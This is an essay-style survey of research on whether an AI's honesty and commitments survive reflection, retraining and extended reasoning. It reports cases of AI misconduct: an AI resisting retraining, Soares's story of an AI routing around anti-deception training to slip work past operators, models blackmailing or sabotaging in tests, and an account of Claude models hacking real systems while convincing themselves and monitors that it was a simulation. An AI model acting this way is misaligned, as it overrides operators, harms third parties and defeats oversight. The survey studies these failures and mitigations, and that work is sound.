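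Caring about later honesty can also give an AI a reason to resist retraining. The Gradient's capped scores offer a way to protect the AI's later honesty without causing this resistance. Suppose, as before, that an act scores up to 10 for its own honesty and up to 3 for the AI's future honesty. Leaving the button alone scores 13 and pressing it scores 10, so the AI leaves it alone. If the AI could prevent retraining only by lying to its developer, lying would score at most 3 and telling the truth would score at least 10, so it would tell the truth.

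But this AI protects its honesty less strongly than it avoids lying. It would tell a single lie only if that gained it more than 10 points on another goal, but it would press the button, and so stop caring about lies, for any gain of more than 3.

A commenter on *Foom & Doom 2* pointed out a similar gap when an AI builds a successor. An AI that wants more people to live will build a successor that wants the same, but an AI that only refuses to commit murder itself may not care whether its successor would. The commenter compared this refusal to disgust at picking up insects. Someone who feels that disgust may be happy for another person to pick the insects up, and may even want to lose the disgust if it becomes a nuisance.

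Another commenter replied that integrity is not like disgust. If you asked someone with integrity to build an AI that has it too, and to tell you if they wouldn't really try, they would either try or tell you. It would also be odd to refuse to edit a norm out of yourself but leave it out of your successor, because your future self is a kind of successor. The critic accepted that this would work for an AI with that much integrity, but objected that nobody knows how to build integrity that lasts as an AI becomes more intelligent.

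### A restraint the AI doesn't share

In *Deep Deceptiveness* (2023), Nate Soares argues that an AI trained not to deceive may eventually get around that restraint. In his deliberately fanciful story, an AI designs experiments for a laboratory run by people. Training has given it mechanisms that shut down any thought leading towards deception.

The AI notices that long lists of instructions cause delays. The delays happen because the operators stop to review the lists, but the AI can't think about that, since thoughts about operator review lead towards deception. Instead, it infers that a very long list has more than a 1 per cent chance of locking up the laboratory for 200 years.

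A part of the AI that monitors its reasoning detects that its thoughts keep stalling, and tries a method that has worked on other problems. It represents the situation as an abstract network, using points for the operators and numbers for how carefully each one checks the AI's work, and searches for a solution. The solution is to wait for a particular weekday and send a dozen or so small requests first. This would get the long list past the operators, but the mechanisms don't react, because they have never had to recognise deception in a network. The AI translates the solution back, discovers that there are thoughts it can't think directly, and begins to investigate why.

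Soares argues that the underlying problem is that deceiving the operators would in fact serve the AI's goals, and a general reasoner is good at finding and using such facts. Developers can't train away the methods it uses to find them, because looking at a problem from a new angle is much of what makes it intelligent. They could instead build an AI whose goals deception wouldn't serve, or try to ensure that the AI never realises deception would help. The second option would require them to understand the AI's thinking far better than people who propose simply penalising deception seem to expect.

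The AI could also get around its training by writing another AI without the mechanisms, which isn't in itself deceptive. Mark Xu of ARC, an AI safety research group, asked why the AI in the story would use something as exotic as a network when a more mundane workaround might exist. Soares thought this was a fair question.

Byrnes objects to picturing honesty as a rule that an AI follows grudgingly while it searches for loopholes. Someone who sincerely wants to be a good friend may put all their intelligence and creativity into being one. An AI that wanted to be honest in this way would look for ways its plans might mislead the operators, and would be glad to find them in time. If it noticed that the delays had something to do with the operators, it could ask them.

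Byrnes isn't certain, but he thinks some people are probably wrong, or at least overstating the case, when they expect an AI to give up its other values in favor of its goals once it reflects on them. Whether two values can coexist depends partly on how the agent combines them. Suppose an AI has ten hours to divide between research and checking that its reports don't mislead anyone, and it scores a plan by multiplying the hours spent on each. It will spend five hours on each, for a score of 25. If it deleted its concern for honesty, it would spend all ten hours on research, which scores zero by its present standard, so it has a strong reason to keep that concern.

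Other ways of combining the values protect honesty less. If the AI instead counted 2 points for each hour of research and 1 for each hour of checking, it would spend all ten hours on research. Its concern for honesty would survive without affecting what it did.

One reader who sided with Soares doubted that the two values would start out equal. Rewards for research train the AI towards something definite, while penalties for deception cover scattered bad acts. The AI might come out of training with a strong desire to do research and a set of reflexive aversions to particular acts, and on reflection treat those aversions as obstacles. Penalties can also make thinking about deception unpleasant, so the AI avoids asking whether its plans are deceptive. Rewarding honest acts as well as punishing dishonest ones might help with both problems.

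Byrnes agrees with Soares that present training methods are inadequate. He thinks the language models of 2025 generally seemed nice because they had learned to imitate human writing, and he expects this to protect people less as more of an AI's ability comes from rewards for success. He says nobody yet knows how to write a reward that would make the kind of AI he expects in future care about people. But the story of the laboratory doesn't show that a capable AI couldn't be wholeheartedly honest.

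### Keeping the word and changing its meaning

An AI that wants to be honest can still end up misleading people if its idea of honesty changes. Suppose the purchasing AI first counts a message as dishonest if the AI knows it will leave a supplier with a false belief. It then makes an exception for beliefs the supplier could easily have checked, later for beliefs the supplier never asked about, and finally for beliefs that do no measurable harm. Each change looks like a sensible clarification. If the AI compares each definition only with the previous one, it may never notice how much its idea of honesty has changed overall.

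A rule that requires consent has a similar weakness. One contributor imagined a very persuasive assistant that must ask its user's permission before doing anything unusual. An assistant that can think of a thousand ways to ask can choose the one most likely to get the answer it wants, so the requirement no longer protects the user. The contributor first thought that an AI pursuing its goals would find a way round almost any rule like this, but three years later thought that an agent could use its intelligence to check whether a plan violated the spirit of a rule, as people committed to honesty do without trying to maximise their own honesty.

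The contributor still had several worries. An AI that trains continually on the profits of 100,000 businesses may come to interpret honesty in whatever way is most profitable. It is also unclear what deferring to people would mean for an AI that can persuade them of anything. And there may be strange messages that any outsider would call dishonest but that happen to look acceptable to this AI, which will send a lot of them if they work better than honest ones.

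Understanding what a rule is for can help an AI resist this kind of drift. If the purchasing AI knows that suppliers rely on its messages when they decide what to ship, it can see that an exception for questions they didn't ask would defeat the rule's purpose. But an AI that thinks about purposes may also conclude that a particular lie would serve the purpose better than the truth. Combining a trait with a strict rule against false statements would still block that lie.

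Joe Carlsmith worries less than Yudkowsky and Soares do about an AI's values drifting. He argues in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be* that developers don't need an AI whose long-term goals they would be happy to see it pursue to the limit. To help make later AIs safe, developers could use AIs of intermediate ability, and he is thinking especially of these. Their idea of honesty would have to survive less pressure than a superintelligence's. But Carlsmith accepts that developers must still ensure that an AI's motives carry over safely to new situations, and must succeed on the first attempt where failure would be dangerous.

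A developer could also keep a fixed set of cases, record what people said about each at the start, and check from time to time whether the AI still agrees. This would probably catch the purchasing AI's growing list of exceptions, but it might miss a change that affected only cases unlike any in the set.

### Does consistency require an AI to give up honesty?

A comment on *The Standard Analogy* summarises the view that virtually any sufficiently advanced AI must act to maximise expected utility over future states of the world. If that view is right, an AI that cared about how it acts, apart from the results, would lose that concern as it became more capable.

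One argument for this view starts from the fact that inconsistent preferences can leave an agent worse off. Suppose an AI prefers supplier A to supplier B, B to C, and C to A, and will pay $1 each time to switch to the one it prefers. After three switches it is back with its original supplier and $3 poorer. If it notices this, it has a good reason to make its preferences consistent.

An honest AI can have consistent preferences, though they can look like the same kind of muddle. It won't tell a supplier a lie that would earn the firm $500, yet it may be content for the firm to earn $500 because a competitor lied to that supplier. In both cases the firm ends up with $500 and the supplier with a false belief. But the AI always ranks "I lied" below "someone else lied", so its preferences don't form a cycle that someone could exploit. By its own standards, avoiding the lie is worth giving up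 $500.

Byrnes objects that the argument assumes what it is supposed to prove, which is that a superintelligent AI would care only about outcomes. He attributed the argument to Yudkowsky, but a commenter replied that Yudkowsky never says that all of a superintelligence's preferences would be about future outcomes. Byrnes then added a note saying he might have misread Yudkowsky.

Some commitments are inconsistent. For example, a risk threshold can let an AI make two promises separately but not in a single contract. On reflection, the AI would probably want to correct this. It could assign a fixed negative value to every broken promise, but then a large enough gain would justify breaking one. Keeping a running total of its risks would also remove the inconsistency, without letting gains outweigh its promises. An AI that preferred simple principles might still choose the fixed value.

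### When the AI learns what its honesty is for

The purchasing AI may discover that its developer made it honest so that suppliers would trade with the firm. It could then conclude that its honesty is only a tool for other people's benefit, and stop treating it as binding. But the developer also gave it the goal of saving money for the firm's benefit. If being instilled for others' benefit discredits the AI's honesty, it also discredits the goal that honesty gets in the way of.

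Bernard Williams argued in *Truth and Truthfulness* (2002) that a value's useful origin can even support it. Queloz (2018) reconstructs the argument in *Williams's Pragmatic Genealogy and Self-Effacing Functionality*. People are in different places at different times, so they all gain by pooling what they know. But the benefit of telling the truth goes largely to others. If people were truthful only when it benefited them, too many would use the pool without contributing to it honestly. The pool therefore needs people who value truthfulness for its own sake.

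Queloz uses the term "self-effacing functionality" for practices that are useful only because people don't engage in them for their usefulness. Eating sweet fruit is not such a practice, because people eat it because they like it but could still eat it for their health if they stopped liking it.

The philosopher Colin McGinn objected that this argument shows only that truthfulness is useful, not that it is valuable in itself. Williams held that something is valuable in itself if people need to treat it that way and can make sense of doing so by connecting it with other things they care about, such as freedom from manipulation. Queloz adds that people can believe without contradiction that truthfulness is both valuable in itself and useful, as long as they don't also believe that it is merely useful.

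This argument does more for an AI that already values honesty than for one that doesn't. Queloz accepts that it gives a determined deceiver no reason to stop. Williams also started from people's own needs, while the purchasing AI's honesty mainly serves the supplier and the firm. Knowing where its honesty came from will therefore support that honesty only if the AI cares about the supplier and the firm or needs their trust. The developer should also tell the AI the truth about why it is honest. If the developer claims that honesty is for the AI's own good and the AI finds out otherwise, it has a fair reason to reconsider being honest.

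### One thought too many

An AI might accept where its honesty came from and still believe that only results can justify it. Williams doubted that people can live by their commitments while justifying them by their results. In his best-known example, a man can save only one of two people in danger, one of whom is his wife. If he saves her because she is his wife and because it is permissible to save one's wife in such situations, he has had "one thought too many". *The Alienation Objection* describes how critics use this phrase to argue that utilitarianism alienates people from those they love.

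*Alienation, Consequentialism, and the Demands of Morality* (Railton, 1984) argues that someone can hold both attitudes, and contrasts two husbands to show how. John says he takes care of his wife because people should help each other when they are well placed to do so, and he knows her needs best. She might be hurt to hear this. Juan says he loves his wife. When a friend asks about all the needier people he could help, Juan adds that the world is better when people can have marriages like his. He doesn't look after his wife to improve the world, but he would try to live differently if he thought his way of life was morally indefensible.

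Railton suggests that Juan may be a sophisticated consequentialist, someone who aims to live the life with the best results but doesn't decide each act by calculating them. He compares Juan to a tennis player whose obsession with winning is spoiling his game. On a professional's advice, the player learns to enjoy tennis for its own sake, and he plays better. Railton writes that "contingency is not expendability": the player's enjoyment is genuine, even though he would have given up trying to enjoy tennis that way if his game hadn't improved.

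Railton holds that an act can be wrong even when it comes from the best disposition, so he avoids the step that caused Gauthier so much trouble. Someone who has learned to help quickly in emergencies will sometimes make things worse by not stopping to think. Railton says that it was right to acquire the habit but that those acts are still wrong.

Williams thought that this kind of view still asks people to take too detached a view of themselves. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bernard Williams* (2006) quotes his argument that people can't regard their own moral dispositions merely as devices for producing good results, because those dispositions are part of what gives their lives meaning. That may be true of people, but nobody knows whether anything similar is true of an AI.

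Cocking and Oakley (1995), in *Indirect consequentialism, friendship, and the problem of alienation*, argue that the problem extends beyond the thoughts and aims of a person like Juan to the conditions that govern his relationships. If he would end a friendship once it stopped producing the best results, that affects what kind of friendship it is, even if he never thinks about results while with his friend.

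A supplier has more reason to worry about this objection than about Williams's, because the supplier cares about when the AI would stop paying, not what it thinks about while paying. Juan's wife can rely on him partly because, as Railton notes, affection seldom changes overnight. But an AI that can edit itself could drop its honesty after the supplier has shipped and restore it before the next order, which would make it as unreliable as Parfit's argument about temporary dispositions suggests.

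An AI of Railton's kind therefore needs to limit when it reviews its commitments. It could allow itself to give up promise-keeping only for promises it hasn't yet made, and only after warning its partners. It could review this limit too, so the limit will last only if the AI cares about people who have already relied on its word. Suppose a supplier has delivered goods to such an AI, which has promised to pay on Friday. On Wednesday, the AI concludes that keeping promises no longer has the best results. It would still pay on Friday, and it would tell the supplier to ask for payment in advance next time.

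## What do experiments show about deliberation, training and commitment?

In most experiments on deliberation, a language model makes a single choice, either immediately or after writing out some reasoning. This is much briefer than an AI reviewing its commitments, but if thinking tends to weaken commitments, the effect might still appear. So far, some results suggest that it does weaken them, and others suggest the opposite.

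### Reasoning that led to more honesty

Yuan, Ghandeharioun and colleagues (2026), in *Think Before You Lie*, gave models everyday dilemmas in which being honest means giving something up. In one, a manager praises an employee for an analysis that a teammate produced. The employee can accept the praise, or correct the manager and lose a raise of between $1,000 and $100,000. The model had to either choose at once or reason first, sometimes for as many as 64 sentences.

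Models that chose without reasoning first favoured the honest option about 80 per cent of the time, and tended to favour it less when honesty required a greater sacrifice. Reasoning made them more honest, and longer reasoning generally increased the effect. People, by contrast, seem to become less honest when they have time to deliberate, according to experiments that Yuan and colleagues cite.

Yuan and colleagues doubt that finding good arguments for honesty explains why reasoning makes models more honest. They took reasoning written by the model Gemma 27B, cut it off before it revealed the decision, and had another model predict what Gemma would recommend. The predictions were right for about 97 per cent of the reasoning that ended in honesty, but for only 53 per cent of the reasoning that ended in deception. Much of the reasoning read like a balanced list of pros and cons, so a decision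 to deceive could be hard to predict even after nearly 1,000 words. The dilemmas on which reasoning changed the decision also differed between models. Among those where it turned at least one of two models from deception to honesty, it turned both in only about 17 per cent.

The written reasoning showed roughly half of the decisions to deceive. Yuan and colleagues describe this figure, 53 per cent, as no better than chance, which understates how accurate the predictions were. Half of the sample was honest and half deceptive, and the predicting model mislabelled only about 3 per cent of the honest cases as deceptive. Its predictions of deception were therefore right about 95 per cent of the time.

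Yuan and colleagues think the effect occurs partly because honest answers are more stable. Models often switched from deception to honesty when the researchers reworded the dilemma, ran the model again or added random noise to its internal activity, but they seldom switched the other way. The researchers suggest that honesty takes up a larger region of the model's internal states than deception does, so a model that keeps writing tends to become honest and remain so.

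Part of this pattern is arithmetic. Suppose a model gives 80 honest answers and 20 deceptive ones, and gives the same totals when run again. If 10 deceptive answers have become honest, then 10 honest ones must have become deceptive. That is half of the deceptive answers but only an eighth of the honest ones, so the rarer answer will look fragile whatever the reason. Another of the researchers' tests avoids this problem by using equal numbers of cases in which reasoning had changed the answer in each direction. They checked after every sentence which option the model would choose, and it still kept choosing honesty for longer stretches than deception.

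A tendency to fall back on honesty would help our supplier, but the models in this study only recommended actions for someone else. A model might advise an employee to give a teammate credit and still withhold a payment when its own task is to save money.

### Reasoning that led to less cooperation

In *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models*, Li and Shirado (2025) had models play a four-player public goods game, in which the shared pool doubles and is then split equally. Each player does best by giving nothing, but if all four contribute, they all double what they had.

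In a game played once, GPT-4o contributed 96 per cent of the time when it answered directly and 33 per cent of the time after 15 steps of reasoning. Most of the drop came in the first five or six steps. Having the model reconsider its first decision also made it about 58 per cent less likely to contribute. Li and Shirado then compared models built for extended reasoning with models that weren't, running 100 games with each.

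| Models compared | Contributed without extended reasoning | Contributed with it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o and o1 | 96% | 20% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash and its Thinking version | 100% | 2% |
| DeepSeek-V3 and R1 | 23% | 0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, without and with extended thinking | 99% | 93% |

The first three rows compare different models, which may differ in more than how much they reason. Claude is the only model in the table compared with itself, and it hardly changed. GPT-4o changed a great deal when it reasoned step by step, but it had also written its own list of steps. In one trial, the last of its five steps was to "consider uncertainty and ensure self-interest", so it had set its goal before it compared the options.

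When the game lasted ten rounds, groups of four o1 models earned about 740 points on average, while groups of four GPT-4o models earned about 3,932. In mixed groups, o1 earned more than GPT-4o by free-riding on its contributions. So, as in the trust game, calculation helped a player whose partners were more generous, but groups earned less when every member calculated.

Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Corrupted by Reasoning*, found a less uniform pattern in a longer game. Seven copies of a model played 15 rounds, and in each round they could join a group whose members could pay to reward or punish one another. The prompts gave the models no goal. o1-mini contributed a quarter or less of its tokens 69 per cent of the time and o1-preview 51 per cent, while four ordinary models never contributed so little. Models in groups that failed to cooperate tended to explain their choices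 in terms of their own payoffs.

But a third reasoning model, o3-mini, contributed more on average at higher reasoning settings: 9.3 of its 20 tokens on low, 11.1 on medium and 12.6 on high. On high, it also contributed a quarter of its tokens or less in 30 per cent of cases, up from none on medium, so more reasoning seems to have pushed its choices towards both extremes. Both studies tested models that have since been replaced by far more capable ones, so the rates they found may no longer hold.

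### Why the results differ

The experiments presented their choices very differently. A story about taking credit for a teammate's work prompts a model to consider what is right, while a game with players and points prompts it to consider how to do well. If reasoning mostly builds on whatever the question brings to mind, it could make a model more honest in the story and less cooperative in the game. This fits the finding that Claude broke contracts more often when the same payoffs were presented in a story about computing instead of catering.

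The two kinds of choice also test different things. Someone who keeps their points in a public goods game hasn't lied or broken a promise, so a strictly honest agent could do the same. The fall in contributions shows that reasoning can reduce generosity, which isn't the same as weakening a commitment.

A better experiment would use the same choice in every condition, such as whether to pay a supplier. It would vary whether the AI had promised to pay, whether the prompt described the choice in moral or financial terms, whether the AI acted or only gave advice, and whether it reasoned first. If reasoning made the AI less likely to pay only when it had not promised to, then reasoning would not have weakened its commitment to its promises.

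Peng, Chen and colleagues (2026) provide more direct evidence of weakened restraint in *Large Reasoning Models Learn Better Alignment from Flawed Thinking*. They found that models refuse fewer harmful requests when their reasoning starts from a flawed premise, though they can be trained to recover.

The reasoning in these experiments is short and concerns what to do in a single case. It doesn't address whether to keep valuing honesty, and the models had no power to change their values. The philosophical worry is about an agent that can reconsider its values and change them over a long time. Results from a few paragraphs of reasoning can't settle that worry, but a model working alone for many hours is somewhat closer to such an agent.

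### When a task outruns restraint

In September 2026 Anthropic assessed four incidents in which its Claude models had broken into real computer systems during security tests. In each test, the model was given a hacking exercise against a fictional target and told that it had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left it connected. The models worked for about 10 to 34 hours, without the safeguards against hacking that Anthropic builds into its released products.

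The case that worried Anthropic most involved Claude Mythos 5. The model planned to put malicious software in a public library of Python code and expected the fictional target to install it from there. Early on, it wrote that doing this on the real internet would be an attack and wouldn't be acceptable. It then decided that it was probably in a simulation and carried on. Fifteen outside systems installed the software, and the model used login details leaked by one of them to get into a real security company's database.

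Claude kept the restraint against attacking real companies in its stated reasoning but persuaded itself that the restraint didn't apply. When Anthropic showed each piece of evidence separately to other copies of the model, they classified 79 per cent of it as coming from real systems. During the incident, the model clearly identified the systems as real about 1 per cent of the time.

Anthropic also paused the record of the incident at many points and asked the model whether it might be affecting real systems. Soon after the model settled on its plan, up to 88 per cent of its answers acknowledged that it might. By the 250th of nearly 1,900 actions, only about 15 per cent did. In reruns from just before the model settled on the plan, stronger signs of a real system made it much more likely to say that the target might be real, but hardly changed what it did. Only an unambiguous statement that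 it was on the public internet stopped it from uploading the software there. Even then, it looked for a simulated place to upload it in 22 per cent of those reruns.

Reminders worked, but their effect weakened within a few turns. Anthropic inserted a message near the harmful actions telling the model to leave alone any system its task hadn't named. Without a reminder, the model never stopped. It stopped 90 per cent of the time when the reminder was the most recent message, 55 per cent when it had taken one turn since, and 40 per cent after three turns.

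An internal research model stopped as soon as it realised its target was real, though it carried on in most reruns. Claude Opus 4.7 knew it was attacking a real company but assumed the exercise allowed it, and it became much less likely to proceed when Anthropic added clues that nobody had authorised the attack. Anthropic found no attempt to conceal anything and no goal beyond the assigned exercise. It thinks such behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody has told the model to carry out an attack.

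The incidents still show how a commitment can fail without the agent reconsidering its values. A purchasing AI that would never cheat a real supplier could keep the money by deciding that the supplier was part of a test. It would be judging whether its own promise applied, and it would benefit from deciding that it didn't. Its reasoning might also mislead anyone checking it. Anthropic tested new monitors that read a model's reasoning for signs of sabotage or recklessness. They would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because they also accepted the model's insistence that it was in a simulation.

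### Writing down rules and reasons

OpenAI revised its Model Spec, its public description of how its models should behave, in October 2026. *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a passage that says models should treat the side effects of their actions as real unless explicitly instructed otherwise, even if a task looks like a simulation or someone describes it as one. A model that followed this rule wouldn't have to judge whether its surroundings were real, a judgment Claude Mythos 5 got wrong. The revision also says models should not get round a restriction by delegating the forbidden act. For example, an AI that couldn't lie might have another program write its letters.

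Elsewhere the revision relies more on judgment. It organises the guidance around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* says that models need to understand human intentions and values to act sensibly in situations their instructions don't cover. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), faithfulness to human intent is the foundation, and OpenAI acknowledges that its models don't yet fully reflect the document. The company is exploring new training methods to help models learn the five values and follow the document's principles, but hasn't yet shared results.

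OpenAI doesn't want its models to work out their conduct from a single goal. It said in *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) that benefiting humanity is the company's aim, not one that its models should pursue on their own initiative. Mowshowitz thinks the revised Model Spec is still a set of rules for action, whereas Anthropic's constitution for Claude emphasizes character and virtue. He also complains that many of the new examples in the Model Spec have obvious answers, and so teach a model little about hard cases.

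In *Claude's new constitution* (2026), Anthropic says that the constitution thoroughly explains what the company intends and why, and that it directly shapes Claude's training. Anthropic is therefore partly betting that a model will apply a principle better if it has learned the reasons for it.

### Do reasons carry over to new situations?

The most direct evidence comes from Anthropic's attempts to stop Claude from blackmailing people in test scenarios. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) now mainly blame a gap in Claude 4's safety training, having previously thought training had accidentally encouraged the blackmail. The safety training had consisted almost entirely of conversations, so it hadn't prepared the model for situations in which it could use tools and act by itself. There, the model seems to have fallen back on what it had learned from human writing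 about how AIs behave, including science fiction.

Kutasov and colleagues trained copies of Claude Sonnet 4 further in different ways. They then measured how often each copy misbehaved in three tests that tempted it to blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime.

| Further training | Average rate of misbehaviour |
| --- | --- |
| None | 22% |
| Examples of an AI not giving in to similar temptations | 15% |
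| Similar examples in which the AI also discusses its ethics and values | About 3% |
| Examples of an AI advising users on their own ethical dilemmas | About 1% |

The training on advice is the most interesting because it didn't resemble the tests. In the training examples the AI advised a user who faced the dilemma, while in the tests the AI had to act. This training took about 3 million tokens (the word fragments that models process), compared with about 85 million for equally good results from examples that resembled the tests. What a model learns to recommend can evidently affect what it does, so the honest recommendations in the experiment by Yuan and colleagues are somewhat more reassuring.

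Training on good behaviour in a narrow set of cases had a more limited effect. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was trained on scenarios resembling the tests, and it almost never blackmailed anyone in the tests. But in situations very different from those in its training, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5.

These results don't isolate the effect of giving reasons. The examples that discussed values came from a model with extra instructions, so they may have been better in other ways. The advice worked well only after Claude had rewritten each answer to fit the constitution more closely. Without that step, the rate of misbehaviour was 19 per cent. The study also compared reasons with examples of good behaviour, not with rules. To test that comparison, researchers could train two models identically, except that one learns a plain rule against blackmail and the other learns the same rule with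 its justification, and then test both in unfamiliar situations.

Kutasov and colleagues conclude that teaching principles and examples together seems to work best. Anthropic had used such methods since Claude Opus 4.5, so they were presumably part of the training of Claude Mythos 5, a later model, but didn't prevent its break-in. Anthropic found that more alignment training reduced biased reasoning in a separate test. In a simulation of the break-in, two newer models took severely harmful actions about 30 per cent of the time, compared with about 80 per cent for Claude Mythos 5.

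### Which reasons a model learns

If a model learns from reasons, it matters which reasons its developer gives. In *Emergent Alignment and the Projectability of Ethical Personas*, Del Pinal, Lee and colleagues (2026) started with Mistral 7B, a small model trained to be helpful but not to be safe. They trained copies of it under four constitutions. Three based moral judgments on consequences, duties and virtues respectively, and the fourth required the AI to obey and serve humans. The requests were the same for all four versions, and another model revised the answers to fit each constitution.

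Some copies received safety examples of many kinds, while others received only examples about harassment or only examples about illegal acts. The narrow training also made models safer on topics it had not covered. The original model had answered more than 90 per cent of harmful requests unsafely, and even the least successful narrow training cut that share by about 56 percentage points.

The models also picked up the ethical outlook behind their training. Del Pinal and colleagues asked them whether they would endorse 360 statements, such as that one has a duty to follow certain moral rules whatever the consequences. Training on answers revised in light of consequences made models less likely to endorse statements of duty, and training on answers revised in light of duty had the opposite effect, even though the constitutions mostly led to similar refusals. A developer who teaches an AI to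 be honest because honesty has good results may therefore also be teaching it that rules should be broken when doing so has better results.

That inference needs testing on larger models and on behaviour. A model that endorses a statement about duty might still keep money it owes a supplier if it could. The study also found no consistent ranking of the four approaches. With varied safety examples, the model trained on virtues was the safest overall. With only harassment examples, the model trained on consequences was the safest, but it was worse than the duty and virtue models at refusing to spread misinformation.

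*Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations* (2026) examines how training a model to follow one value changes its behaviour on others, across 66 values. The model's internal activity while it applied a value predicted these changes much better than the value's written description did. Because the description isn't a dependable way to foresee such effects, a developer who trains an AI to be loyal should check what happens to its honesty, even if the description of loyalty doesn't mention lying.

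A model may also act differently from the principle it states. *Self-CTRL* (2026) tests two ways to fix this. The model writes a rule for how it handles certain requests, and training then either changes the rule to predict its behaviour better or changes its behaviour to match the rule. Both methods worked for refusals of unsafe requests, and changing the behaviour didn't make the models refuse too much.

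The two kinds of training would help a supplier in different ways. Suppose a buyer's AI says that it always pays but withholds the final payment whenever it can. Training it to follow its stated rule would get the supplier paid. Training it to state the rule it actually follows would leave it just as willing to cheat, but the supplier would know not to ship the last order on credit.
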